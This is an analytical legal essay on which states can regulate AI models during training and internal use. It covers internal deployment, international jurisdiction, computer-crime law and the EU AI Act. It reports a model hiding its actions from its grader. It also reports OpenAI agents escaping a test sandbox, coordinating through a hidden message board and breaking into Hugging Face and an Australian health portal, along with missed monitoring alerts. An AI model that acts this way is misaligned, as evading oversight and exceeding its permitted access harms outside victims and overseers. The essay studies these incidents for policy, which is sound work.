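# Legal jurisdiction over AI risks during training and internal use

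## How laws reach an AI model, and what they miss before release

Jurisdiction is a state's legal power over people, companies and events. States have so far regulated AI mainly at release, and many AI laws apply only once someone sells a model, opens it to the public or supplies it on a particular market. A developer may hold a powerful model for weeks or months before then, and some models are never released. During that time, insiders can misuse the model, thieves can copy it, and it can misbehave on the developer's own computers. Which state may then step in, and by what means, depends partly on the wording of AI laws and partly on much older rules of international law.

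### From training to release

A frontier model is one at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. Developers begin with pre-training, in which thousands of specialised chips in one or more data centres process vast amounts of text and adjust the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Lawmakers use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes, as a rough measure of how capable the model will be. Pre-training produces a model that predicts text, which the developer then turns into a usable assistant in post-training, largely by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success.

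Developers test a model throughout its development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws, describes "snapshots" taken at various points in training and a "helpful only" version without any safeguards. At some point the developer lets its own staff work with the model. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this internal deployment and define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization"; some laws call it internal use. A model is released when anyone outside the developer gets access, whether the public or a few chosen customers.

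The stages overlap. Anthropic's staff worked with early versions of Mythos Preview before the final version existed. A model can also be on sale while doing sensitive work inside the company, such as producing training data for its successor. For this reason, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, prefer a definition without the word "exclusively".

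Anthropic gave its staff access to Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. It announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, when it gave a small number of partners access for defensive security work. Frontier companies normally use their models internally for weeks or months before release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, outside testers first received a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and OpenAI released the model on 7 August, so a working model existed at least four weeks before the public could use it.

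These intervals may be getting longer. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and disagreement over whether to reserve future models for internal use only. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) gives commercial reasons to expect longer intervals. Release takes work on safeguards, interfaces and legal review, which slows down a company that would rather use its best model to build the next one. Each release also risks a hostile reaction from government or the public. Patel's argument is a forecast based on incentives, but it is consistent with Mills's reporting.

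### Hazards that come before release

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing a model shortly before release comes too late for some risks. Crash tests and clinical trials mainly protect the people who will use the car or medical device, so it makes sense to run them before sale. A powerful AI model, however, can endanger people who never use it, even while it is still on the developer's machines. METR compares such models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which security duties begin long before use. It still considers testing before release probably necessary, but says developers should also test earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use.

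Dangerous capabilities are the most obvious hazard. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could, without human help, discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in major operating systems and web browsers. Largely for that reason, the company decided against general release. But even before that decision, an employee with bad intentions, or an intruder using an employee's account, could have used an internal version to find and exploit such flaws. Anthropic recognised some danger in internal use and, for the first time, held a 24-hour review before making the model widely available inside the company, to gain assurance that it would not damage the company's own systems.

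Theft becomes a risk as soon as a model's weights are worth stealing. METR notes that a developer can stop outsiders from misusing a model by withdrawing it, and can stop staff from misusing it by ending internal use, but the finished weights can be stolen for as long as a copy exists. US security agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based firms had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The firms used distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Distillation requires no copy of the weights, so the warning does not document weight theft. But it suggests that rivals would value the weights, which would give them the whole model, perhaps before its release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the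 company had delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security.

Misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues goals or uses methods that its developer did not intend, can appear during training. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in one training episode Mythos Preview worked out how to hide its actions from the program that graded it and left that reasoning out of its written notes. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, which no customer ever saw. Anthropic had given the model wider permissions than its predecessors and supervised it less often because it was usually so reliable, according to a passage of the system card quoted in the forum post *claude mythos preview system card*.

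Such behaviour can also affect systems outside the company. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI's models attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Earlier that year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make it hard to shut down.

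### The act and the place

A legislature that wants to regulate AI risks must choose a legal trigger and a territorial link. The trigger is the act that brings a duty into force, such as release, internal use, a large training run or an export. The link is the connection to a place that the law requires before it applies, such as a market, an office, a data centre or a victim there.

A law's reach depends on both what triggers a duty and how the law links that duty to the state. If a state requires companies to report every large training run in data centres on its territory, the duty covers a foreign company that rents computing power there but not a domestic company that trains abroad. If the legislature keeps the same trigger but links the duty to the location of the company's head office, the law covers the domestic company and misses the foreign one.

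Laws triggered by training compute apply to a model earlier than laws triggered by its release. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that compute thresholds are appealing because large training runs need scarce chips and a great deal of energy, both of which regulators can track. The EU has set its threshold at 10^25 operations, and a since-revoked US executive order set one at 10^26. However, developers now gain much of a model's ability in other ways, such as letting it reason for longer when it answers, and a threshold for pre-training may not count that. A law could also be triggered by a particular internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a newly trained model to help build a more capable one. Patel would also require the developer to release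 the model to the public during the wait.

### When international law lets a state regulate

International law recognises several grounds on which a state may apply its laws to conduct, and the state needs at least one of them. The oldest is territory, which lets a state regulate what happens within its borders, including an act that begins abroad and is completed at home. Under the nationality principle, a state may also regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act.

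Effects jurisdiction goes further and covers foreigners' conduct abroad when the harm falls on the state's territory. It is most developed in competition law. In *Intel v Commission* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice upheld the Commission's power over dealings between the American chipmaker and a Chinese computer manufacturer because those dealings would foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU. The protective principle lets a state legislate against foreign conduct that threatens its security or basic functions, such as espionage or counterfeiting its currency.

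Effects jurisdiction is easiest to defend once harm has occurred, but a model with dangerous capabilities in a foreign data centre has not yet harmed anyone. The Court in *Intel* accepted probable effects as sufficient, and a government could argue that the likely consequences of the model's theft or escape meet the same standard. But that would apply a doctrine about markets to a risk of uncertain size, and other states could reasonably object.

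A state's power to enforce its laws is much narrower than its power to make them. The classic authority is the *Lotus* case, which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1927. A French steamer had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch when his ship reached Constantinople. The Court allowed the prosecution, but it also held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. Turkey could therefore apply its criminal law to the collision, but it could not have sent police to France to arrest the officer.

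This limit also applies to searches made over the internet. In 2000, FBI agents in the United States logged in to servers in Russia and copied the files of two suspected hackers. An American court admitted the evidence, but the Russian authorities opened a criminal case against one of the agents. A regulator who remotely examined a model in a foreign data centre without the host country's consent would risk a criminal case there too.

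A state can put pressure on people and property within its reach. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, communications and cloud companies subject to American jurisdiction must comply with orders to hand over data they control, even when it is stored abroad. The order takes effect on the company at home, so no American official needs to enter the foreign data centre.

Suppose a company with its head office in the United States trains a model in a Norwegian data centre, and during testing the model breaks into a hospital's servers in Japan. The United States is the home state, where the developer is established and makes its decisions, and Norway is the host state, where the data centre is located.

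| State | Grounds for making rules | What it can do without another state's consent |
|---|---|---|
| United States (home state) | Territory, for decisions at head office; nationality of the company | Search the offices, question staff, order the company to stop or to produce records it holds abroad, if US law provides for it |
| Norway (host state) | Territory, for what happens in the data centre | Inspect the data centre, seize equipment, cut off the computing power, if Norwegian law provides for it |
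| Japan (state of the victim) | Territory, because the intrusion ended there; effects; possibly protection of the state | Investigate at the hospital, bring charges, act against any assets or sales the company has in Japan |

All three states may make rules about the same event, and no general principle settles whose rules take priority. Only the United States and Norway can act directly against the developer or the machines, and Japan's leverage depends on whether the company does business there.

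### Why so many duties begin at the market

Product law has long attached its main duties to market entry, which works well for ordinary goods. A defective toy in a factory endangers few people, and workplace law protects them. The danger spreads when the toy is sold, and officials can see the sale. Selling the toy in a country also creates a territorial link and lets officials enforce the law without foreign cooperation, by ordering the toy off the shelves. When a developer keeps a model to itself, the state where customers would have been loses the event that triggers these duties, the territorial link and this means of enforcement.

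China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to the use of generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, research institutions and other bodies that develop or apply the technology without offering such services to the public there. Because the exemption covers those that "apply" the technology and does not require a research purpose, a company could run a highly capable model throughout its own business and remain outside the Measures. The draft published in April 2023 had no such exemption.

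The Measures include duties about training. Article 7, for example, requires providers to use data and base models from lawful sources. But those duties fall on providers of services, so they apply to a model's training only if someone offers the model to the public. Article 20 allows Chinese authorities to arrange technical and other measures against services from abroad that break the rules, which in practice means blocking access from inside China. Blocking is useful only against a service that people in China are trying to reach.

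China may move away from this approach. Caputo noted in 2025 that a draft of a comprehensive AI law had been circulating there since 2023, and the government might still enact it. The final text would determine whether the law covers the training and internal use exempted in 2023.

### Three gaps, and a circular problem

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examine the EU AI Act and its code of practice, California's and New York's frontier AI statutes, and a bill in the US Congress. They trace the weaknesses they found to product law's assumptions that development ends before deployment begins, that risk comes from outside users, and that legal duties begin when a product enters the market.

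One weakness is unclear scope. Some texts define deployment in a way that leaves out use inside the company, and others exempt research without marking where research ends. Using a model to write code for its successor, for example, is both research and part of the company's daily work. Even the two state laws, which expressly cover internal use, refer to using a model "extensively" without defining the word. Stix and colleagues, who are more hopeful, reviewed over 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read to cover more than public or commercial release. A broad reading may be available, but a developer with a great deal at stake has a strong reason to argue for the narrow one.

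The laws also rely on assessments at fixed points, while internal models change continuously. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February by training it further and connecting it to new tools. By March it may be substantially more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a new assessment under the company's own criteria. An assessed system can also branch into several variants that develop separately. Quarterly reports help, but they arrive after the changes have been made, and the state laws require summaries rather than the test data.

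The most serious gap, to my reader's eye or anyone's, is that regulators cannot see.

 

Officials can learn about a released model even if the company does not cooperate, because users complain, researchers run tests, and journalists and competitors look for faults. They have none of these sources for an internal model. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear regulation in the United States, where inspectors work on site at the plants and have direct access to monitoring data.

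Outsiders' knowledge of internal models comes largely from what developers have agreed to show them. In the exercise of early 2026, METR let the companies remove non-public information and withdraw silently at any point before they approved its use. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But readers cannot check those conclusions against the redacted evidence, and neither can a government that has no legal power to demand it.

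This lack of visibility creates a circular problem. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls within its jurisdiction before demanding information about it. With an internal model, the developer holds the facts that would establish jurisdiction, such as the training compute, capabilities and uses, and the regulator may have no power to demand them until it has established jurisdiction. The congressional bill, for example, would require developers to provide code, training data and weights on request, but officials must first know whom to ask.

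This circularity is less of a problem in practice than in theory because frontier developers are few and well known. Caputo suggests that regulators have probably relied on this. But officials still don't know which models these companies are running or what the models can do. If many more firms could build frontier models, finding the companies would become a problem again. A legislature can also break the circle by requiring developers to come forward. New York's registration duty requires them to identify themselves but not to disclose their internal models.

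### How much of the gap is a choice

A state has full territorial power over the offices, staff and decisions of a developer based there, and international law allows it to regulate them before a model is released. If its statutes apply only from release, the legislature either chose that point or copied it from product law without much thought.

There are good reasons to limit regulation of AI models before release. Kwon and Casper themselves warn that a narrow research exemption could burden legitimate work and discourage useful experiments. Safety researchers sometimes need a model without safeguards, or one deliberately made to misbehave, and treating each such experiment like a commercial launch would slow down their work. Disclosure also carries risks. Charnock and colleagues note that it can reveal trade secrets, help attackers get around safeguards, or push competitors to speed up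 their own internal use of AI. They think developers can avoid most of these problems by publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders through secure channels. That seems right for trade secrets, provided the regulator can keep them. It is less clear that this would ease the burden on research, which comes from having to report at all.

These arguments concern how a home state should use its power, and they support a carefully drawn exemption more strongly than a law that doesn't mention internal use. They also apply only to states that have that power. In the invented case, Japan may forbid the intrusion and prosecute it, but however it writes its law, it cannot inspect the Norwegian data centre or the American head office unless the country concerned agrees.

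## The OpenAI breaches of 2026 and the states that could act

In September 2026, Australia was in much the same position as Japan in the invented case. In June, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own by running commands and using other software) belonging to the American company OpenAI had broken into a government health portal. OpenAI told the government nearly three months later. In July, OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, another American company. No customer was using the agents in either case. Laws that apply only once a model is released were of little use, so any state that wanted to act had to turn to general laws against computer crime.

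### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The company had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the models off the internet. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents began to escape on 8 July by exploiting a flaw in a software service inside the research environment. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test tasks, found login credentials that its users had left exposed online, and used them to get in.

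Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of the "workers" that process Hugging Face's datasets. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. Within 13 hours they went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents also used someone's account at a storage company and broke into an application that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal.

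An internal-only research model did most of this. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold, and the company had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Only a few staff used it. A test version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards played a smaller part. In July OpenAI had referred to "an even more capable pre-release model", but its August report describes a prototype "not intended for release". The difference matters legally because a duty to test or report before release will eventually apply to a model intended for release, but never to one that the developer means to keep internal.

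Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but it did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI got in touch the next day as an ordinary customer to ask whether its data was safe. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about activity inside the company's network, and a day later its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that this was how OpenAI found out that it was responsible. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. According to people familiar with the investigation, cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking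 a company*, Hugging Face had long contained the threat and the FBI knew of it by the time OpenAI noticed anything.

OpenAI could have noticed sooner. In May, agents in training runs began leaving one another messages in an internal software service, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw this around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents' activity brought the service down, responders found that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, one day before the escape began.

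The company accepts that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. It concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. It focuses on how the agents collaborated through a hidden message board to carry out the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Those dates cover the attack but not the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, or the week in which OpenAI failed to connect the attack with its own tests. A regulator asking whether the company had been careless would want to start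 with the periods left out.

### The Medicare portal and other incidents found in old logs

Developers found several more incidents only by reviewing their records. Anthropic reviewed its test runs and disclosed three incidents. OpenAI reviewed billions of evaluation and training runs, and by 12 August its security team had recorded a breach of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian portal for data on the country's public health insurance scheme.

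Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs that case from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal agent without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending on request. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. It also created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the data as aggregated medical statistics, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the agent also accessed three other systems.

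OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and four weeks after its own team had recorded it. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it the following afternoon. The office of Prime Minister Anthony Albanese heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Albanese disclosed it on 23 September while in New York for the United Nations General Assembly.

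### Training, testing or internal use

The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, but the Medicare case is harder to classify. Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026) carries an agency report that OpenAI was running "training exercises" to rate the performance of its models, a description that combines training and testing. OpenAI's later review also covered both training and evaluation runs. A test seems more likely than training, since the purpose of a test is to rate performance. The request to research medical spending resembles ordinary office work, but none of these accounts describes an employee using the agent for the company's own business.

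The answer matters for any law that applies only once a model is deployed internally. Such a law may not cover a test or a training run, even though an agent can attack an outside server just as well during either. California's frontier AI law required no report from OpenAI. The EU AI Act may have required one, depending on how it treats models that never reach the market. Computer-crime law avoids this problem because it applies to the intrusion itself.

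### Which states had a claim

The two breaches gave different states a claim, and the overlap between the home state and the victim's state made a large practical difference.

| State | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Medicare portal, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Home state of both developer and victim: territory and nationality | Home state of the developer: territory and nationality |
| Australia | At most effects, if Australian users lost private data | Territory, because the intrusion ended on an Australian agency's system; effects; possibly protection of the state |
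| Any other state where affected servers stood | Territory, for what happened on those servers | Territory, for what happened on those servers |
| Any other state hosting OpenAI's test machines | Territory, for the part of the conduct that took place there | Territory, for the part of the conduct that took place there |

In the Hugging Face case, American investigators could question staff at both companies and obtain their records without asking another government for help. They had the same power over OpenAI in the Medicare case, but less reason to use it, because the harm was small and fell on a foreign agency. The United States was also the home state in the Anthropic incidents. Any foreign claim over those incidents would depend on whose systems the models had entered.

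Hugging Face uses several public clouds, and a cloud company may keep its machines in more than one country. A state that hosted an affected machine could have opened a case, although it might not have known that the machine was involved. France could have based a claim on the victim instead of the machine's location, because since 2016 its Penal Code has treated an online offence against a company with its seat in France as committed on French soil. French entrepreneurs founded Hugging Face, and it still has an office in Paris, but prosecutors would first have had to show that a French company in the group was a victim.

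If OpenAI's test machines were outside the United States, the country hosting them could have stopped them directly. But host states do not normally monitor what data centres on their territory compute, and OpenAI itself did not understand what was happening until 20 July.

### American law and the missing intruder

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It applies to "protected computers", which include almost any machine connected to the internet. Since 2001 it has expressly included machines outside the United States whose use affects American commerce or communications. The Act could therefore cover an attack on Hugging Face and, quite possibly, one launched from California against a server in Australia. It does not distinguish between attacks carried out by released and unreleased software.

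The difficulty is proving intent. The offence that fits best requires a person to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information by doing so. Some other offences in the Act require only recklessness, or no fault at all, as to the damage, but the access must still be intentional. A corporation counts as a person under the Act but an AI agent does not, so a prosecutor would have to show that someone at OpenAI intended the access.

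The Act covers intentional, unauthorised access, whatever the motive. A student who broke into a school's computer to read next week's exam would have no defence on the ground that they only wanted the answers. OpenAI's agents were also only looking for test answers, and Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but this would not be a defence either. OpenAI's better defence is that no human chose to access Hugging Face.

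A prosecutor could point out that OpenAI's staff intended their models to break into computers, since that is what ExploitGym tests, but the intended targets were set up for the test and OpenAI was entitled to attack them. The prosecutor would have to show that someone meant the models to go beyond those targets, or at least knew that they would. The alert of 27 June is the most awkward fact for the company, because responders then learned that agents were using an internal service to move through the network, and the test continued. Even so, the alert concerned OpenAI's own systems and does not show that anybody expected an attack on another company.

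American courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. OpenAI's report describes missed warnings and poor communication between teams, which is closer to negligence. But this is the company's own account, and the Justice Department could test it by subpoenaing internal messages. That power is a large advantage the United States has as OpenAI's home state.

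The rules on corporate crime do not fill the gap either. An American company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. But the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as a legal agent, so a court would still have to ask what the user intended.

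Hugging Face could sue under the same Act, but it would have to prove a violation and face the same question. It could also sue for negligence, which requires no intent, and the warnings of May and June would be good evidence for that claim. However, American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, and a lawsuit between two companies would do little for other people the models put at risk.

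American states have their own computer-crime and consumer-protection laws, and Alabama has opened an investigation. Alabama's offence of computer tampering requires a person to act knowingly, so a criminal case there would probably face the same obstacle. Consumer-protection law is more promising, because a state attorney general can investigate whether a company misled the public about the safety of its products and can demand documents from a company that does business in the state. But such a case would be about what OpenAI told its customers, and would address the safety of an unreleased research model only indirectly.

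The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty that the United States and Australia have both joined, has the same weakness as American law. It requires states to criminalise unauthorised access when somebody commits it intentionally, and its drafters had human hackers in mind. States may go further, but cooperation between countries is easiest when both punish the same conduct.

### Australian law and its reach abroad

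Australia's federal Criminal Code was written with foreign hackers in view.

Australia's computer offences apply to conduct entirely abroad if a result occurs in Australia. An intrusion into an Australian agency's server meets that condition. The Attorney-General must consent before prosecutors charge a foreigner over conduct wholly in another country, which gives the government a chance to weigh the diplomatic consequences.

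The closest offence is unauthorised access to restricted data, which carries a maximum sentence of two years. A person "causes" access under the Code if their conduct substantially contributes to it, so starting an agent that then breaks in might be enough. But the person must also intend the access and know that it is unauthorised, and an employee who asked for research on medical spending probably did neither. The defence could also dispute whether the files were "restricted data", which means data behind an access control system. OpenAI said in its email that the model had got in through the public interface without an account or password.

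Australian law makes it easier than American law does to attribute intention to a company. Under the Code, a court may do so if the company authorised or permitted the offence, and may infer that it did from a corporate culture that tolerated lawbreaking or from a failure to create a culture that required compliance. A prosecutor could cite the missed warnings of May as evidence of such a culture. The argument would be novel because the rule was written on the assumption that an employee, officer or agent carried out the prohibited act, and here software directly carried out the intrusion.

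Nobody has tested these arguments in court. Marles said in September that a taskforce would examine whether the breach was illegal and whether current laws were fit for purpose. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties, according to the Guardian report that Bot Mutiny cites. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked him in November whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

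The Privacy Act 1988 also applies abroad to foreign organisations that carry on business in Australia. It requires them to collect personal information only by lawful and fair means, and the privacy regulator does not have to prove a hacker's intent to show a breach of that rule. If the agent had copied patients' records, the regulator would have had a plausible case against OpenAI. But the data were aggregated statistics, which probably contained no personal information. The Act's duty to notify people of serious data breaches would not have applied to OpenAI either, because it falls on the organisation that holds the data. That organisation was Services Australia, which learned of the breach from OpenAI.

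### What Australia proposes

Australia's response addresses both the lack of intent and the late notice. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, and that officials were slow to see the wider significance of an unintended incident. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations and announced a new AI safety regulator. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

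One recommendation is to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents, including "misaligned behaviour", within a fixed time. If parliament adopts that wording, a developer might have to report an agent that escapes its sandbox even if it harms no one. Another recommendation is to explore protections for companies that promptly report incidents and near misses, modelled on Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict what agencies may do with information that companies volunteer about cyber incidents. The two measures could work well together, because a company's lawyers are likely to advise silence if every report can become evidence against it.

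The Australian government is also considering duties to maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment and to allow independent evaluation of models. Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations. The duty on security controls would cover a model in training, but to enforce it against a laboratory in California, Australia would have to make compliance a condition of doing business in Australia or get the cooperation of the company or the American government.

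The review suggests a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". A company would commit it if an AI model it was responsible for developing engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery, which makes a company liable for bribes paid by its associates unless it had adequate procedures to prevent them. An equivalent offence for AI would let a court judge the company's precautions without having to identify a person who intended the intrusion. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, argued that the people in charge of AI companies should be criminally liable, because the companies are too rich to be deterred by fines.

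This offence would improve on laws written for human hackers, but proving it would still require evidence of what precautions the company took. In the Hugging Face case, that evidence would include OpenAI's 27 June decision to let the test continue, which outsiders know about because OpenAI published it. The new laws also might not have covered the Medicare breach. When a journalist asked Albanese whether they would have, he did not answer directly.

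The review also recommends encouraging frontier companies to establish research, training and safety work in Australia, expressly to "maximise leverage". Staff and machines in Australia would bring part of a developer's work within the state's ordinary territorial powers. But a government competing for investment may hesitate to use the leverage it gains, and companies can keep their most sensitive work elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the breach had also intensified scrutiny of data centre approvals.

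### Effects jurisdiction in practice

Effects jurisdiction is attractive after these incidents because a state can invoke it whether or not the developer planned to release the model, and whether the model was in training, under test or in use. Australia hardly needed it in the Medicare case, because the intrusion ended on an Australian agency's system and the older territorial principle was enough. A claim based on effects alone would have been weaker, because the Court in *Intel* looked for substantial effects and the Australian government called the impact minor.

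The doctrine would matter more to a state with none of the breached machines on its territory. Suppose a Brazilian laboratory had kept private research data on a Hugging Face server in the United States and the agents had copied it. Brazil could still claim jurisdiction based on the laboratory's loss. Whether other states accepted that claim would depend on how serious and foreseeable the loss was. After July 2026, it is harder for a developer to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

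The doctrine would have been difficult to use in July before any harm occurred. On 5 July OpenAI knew that a service inside its research environment had been seriously compromised. A foreign government that also knew might have argued that an attack on outsiders was probable and demanded a halt to the tests. But it would have been relying on a forecast, and OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. The threat of later penalties may make developers more careful before any harm occurs, though it works best when they expect somebody to catch them.

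That expectation was not well founded in the Medicare case. Hugging Face noticed its intruder within days, although it could not tell whose model was responsible. Services Australia learned of its breach from OpenAI, which had searched its old logs without an order from any Australian authority. If OpenAI had not looked, or had kept the result to itself, Australia would have had jurisdiction over an event it knew nothing about. A mandatory reporting law would give companies a reason to disclose breaches, but a regulator would struggle to detect a company that ignored the law.

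Obtaining evidence is a separate obstacle. OpenAI offered Services Australia a briefing and supporting material, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to a parliamentary inquiry. Had the company refused to cooperate, Australian police could not have searched its San Francisco offices. They would have had to ask the US Justice Department for help under the two countries' mutual assistance treaty, and the United States can refuse a request that would harm its security or other essential interests. A request for records about a frontier model's hacking abilities might well raise that concern.

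For some investigations, Australian authorities can move faster by sending orders directly to American communications and cloud companies, under a CLOUD Act agreement in force since January 2024. But they may not use the agreement to target Americans, and the Act counts a company incorporated in the United States as American. Australian police can therefore use it to obtain a suspect's messages from an American provider, but not to investigate the provider itself. Extradition is also of limited use, because a state can extradite an executive but not a company, and prosecutors would first need a case against that individual.

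Australia has some leverage over OpenAI because the company does business there. A state can claim effects jurisdiction even if the developer never released the model that caused the harm, but enforcement may depend on the developer having released something else. If a foreign developer kept all its models for internal use and had no staff or property in Australia, an Australian judgment against it would have little effect unless the developer's home state chose to help enforce it.

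## The EU AI Act and models that are never released

The European Union has a binding law written for AI, whereas Australia had only general laws on computer crime and privacy to apply after the Medicare breach. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also applies to companies based outside the EU, and it is backed by an enforcement office and fines large enough to matter to a frontier developer. But most of its duties begin when a company supplies something on the European market or puts it to use in Europe, and it is unsettled whether those duties cover a model that the developer never releases. Pistillo (2026) argues in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that the Act covers a good deal of internal use, but accepts that the question is open.

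### Systems, models and their different triggers

The Act distinguishes between AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do a wide range of tasks. A system combines one or more models with what else people need to use them, such as an interface, tools and permission to act on other software. ChatGPT is a system, and so is an agent that only the developer's own programmers use.

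Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to providers "placing on the market or putting into service" AI systems in the Union, but to providers of general-purpose models only when they place them on the market there. A provider is a company that develops a system or model and then takes one of those steps under its own name, wherever the company is based.

For internal models, the more important duties have the narrower trigger. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to this class. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the machines they run on against attack. To apply Article 55 to an unreleased model, a regulator has to show that the developer placed the model itself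 on the market. The main duties for AI systems concern sensitive uses such as recruitment or credit scoring. An internal coding agent is not one of those uses, so the Act could apply to it and still require very little.

### Four routes to an internal system

Pistillo sets out four ways in which the Act might cover a system its developer never offers to anyone else. The most natural relies on Article 3(11), which defines putting into service as supplying a system for first use, either to a deployer (whoever uses the system under its own authority) or "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives staff in a European office access to an internal agent has supplied the agent for its own use. The drafters would hardly have included those words if they had meant to exclude internal use. The use must also match the system's "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) ties to the provider's instructions,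 sales material and technical documentation. An internal tool may have few such documents, but if a company builds a system for its staff, their use of it is surely the intended one.

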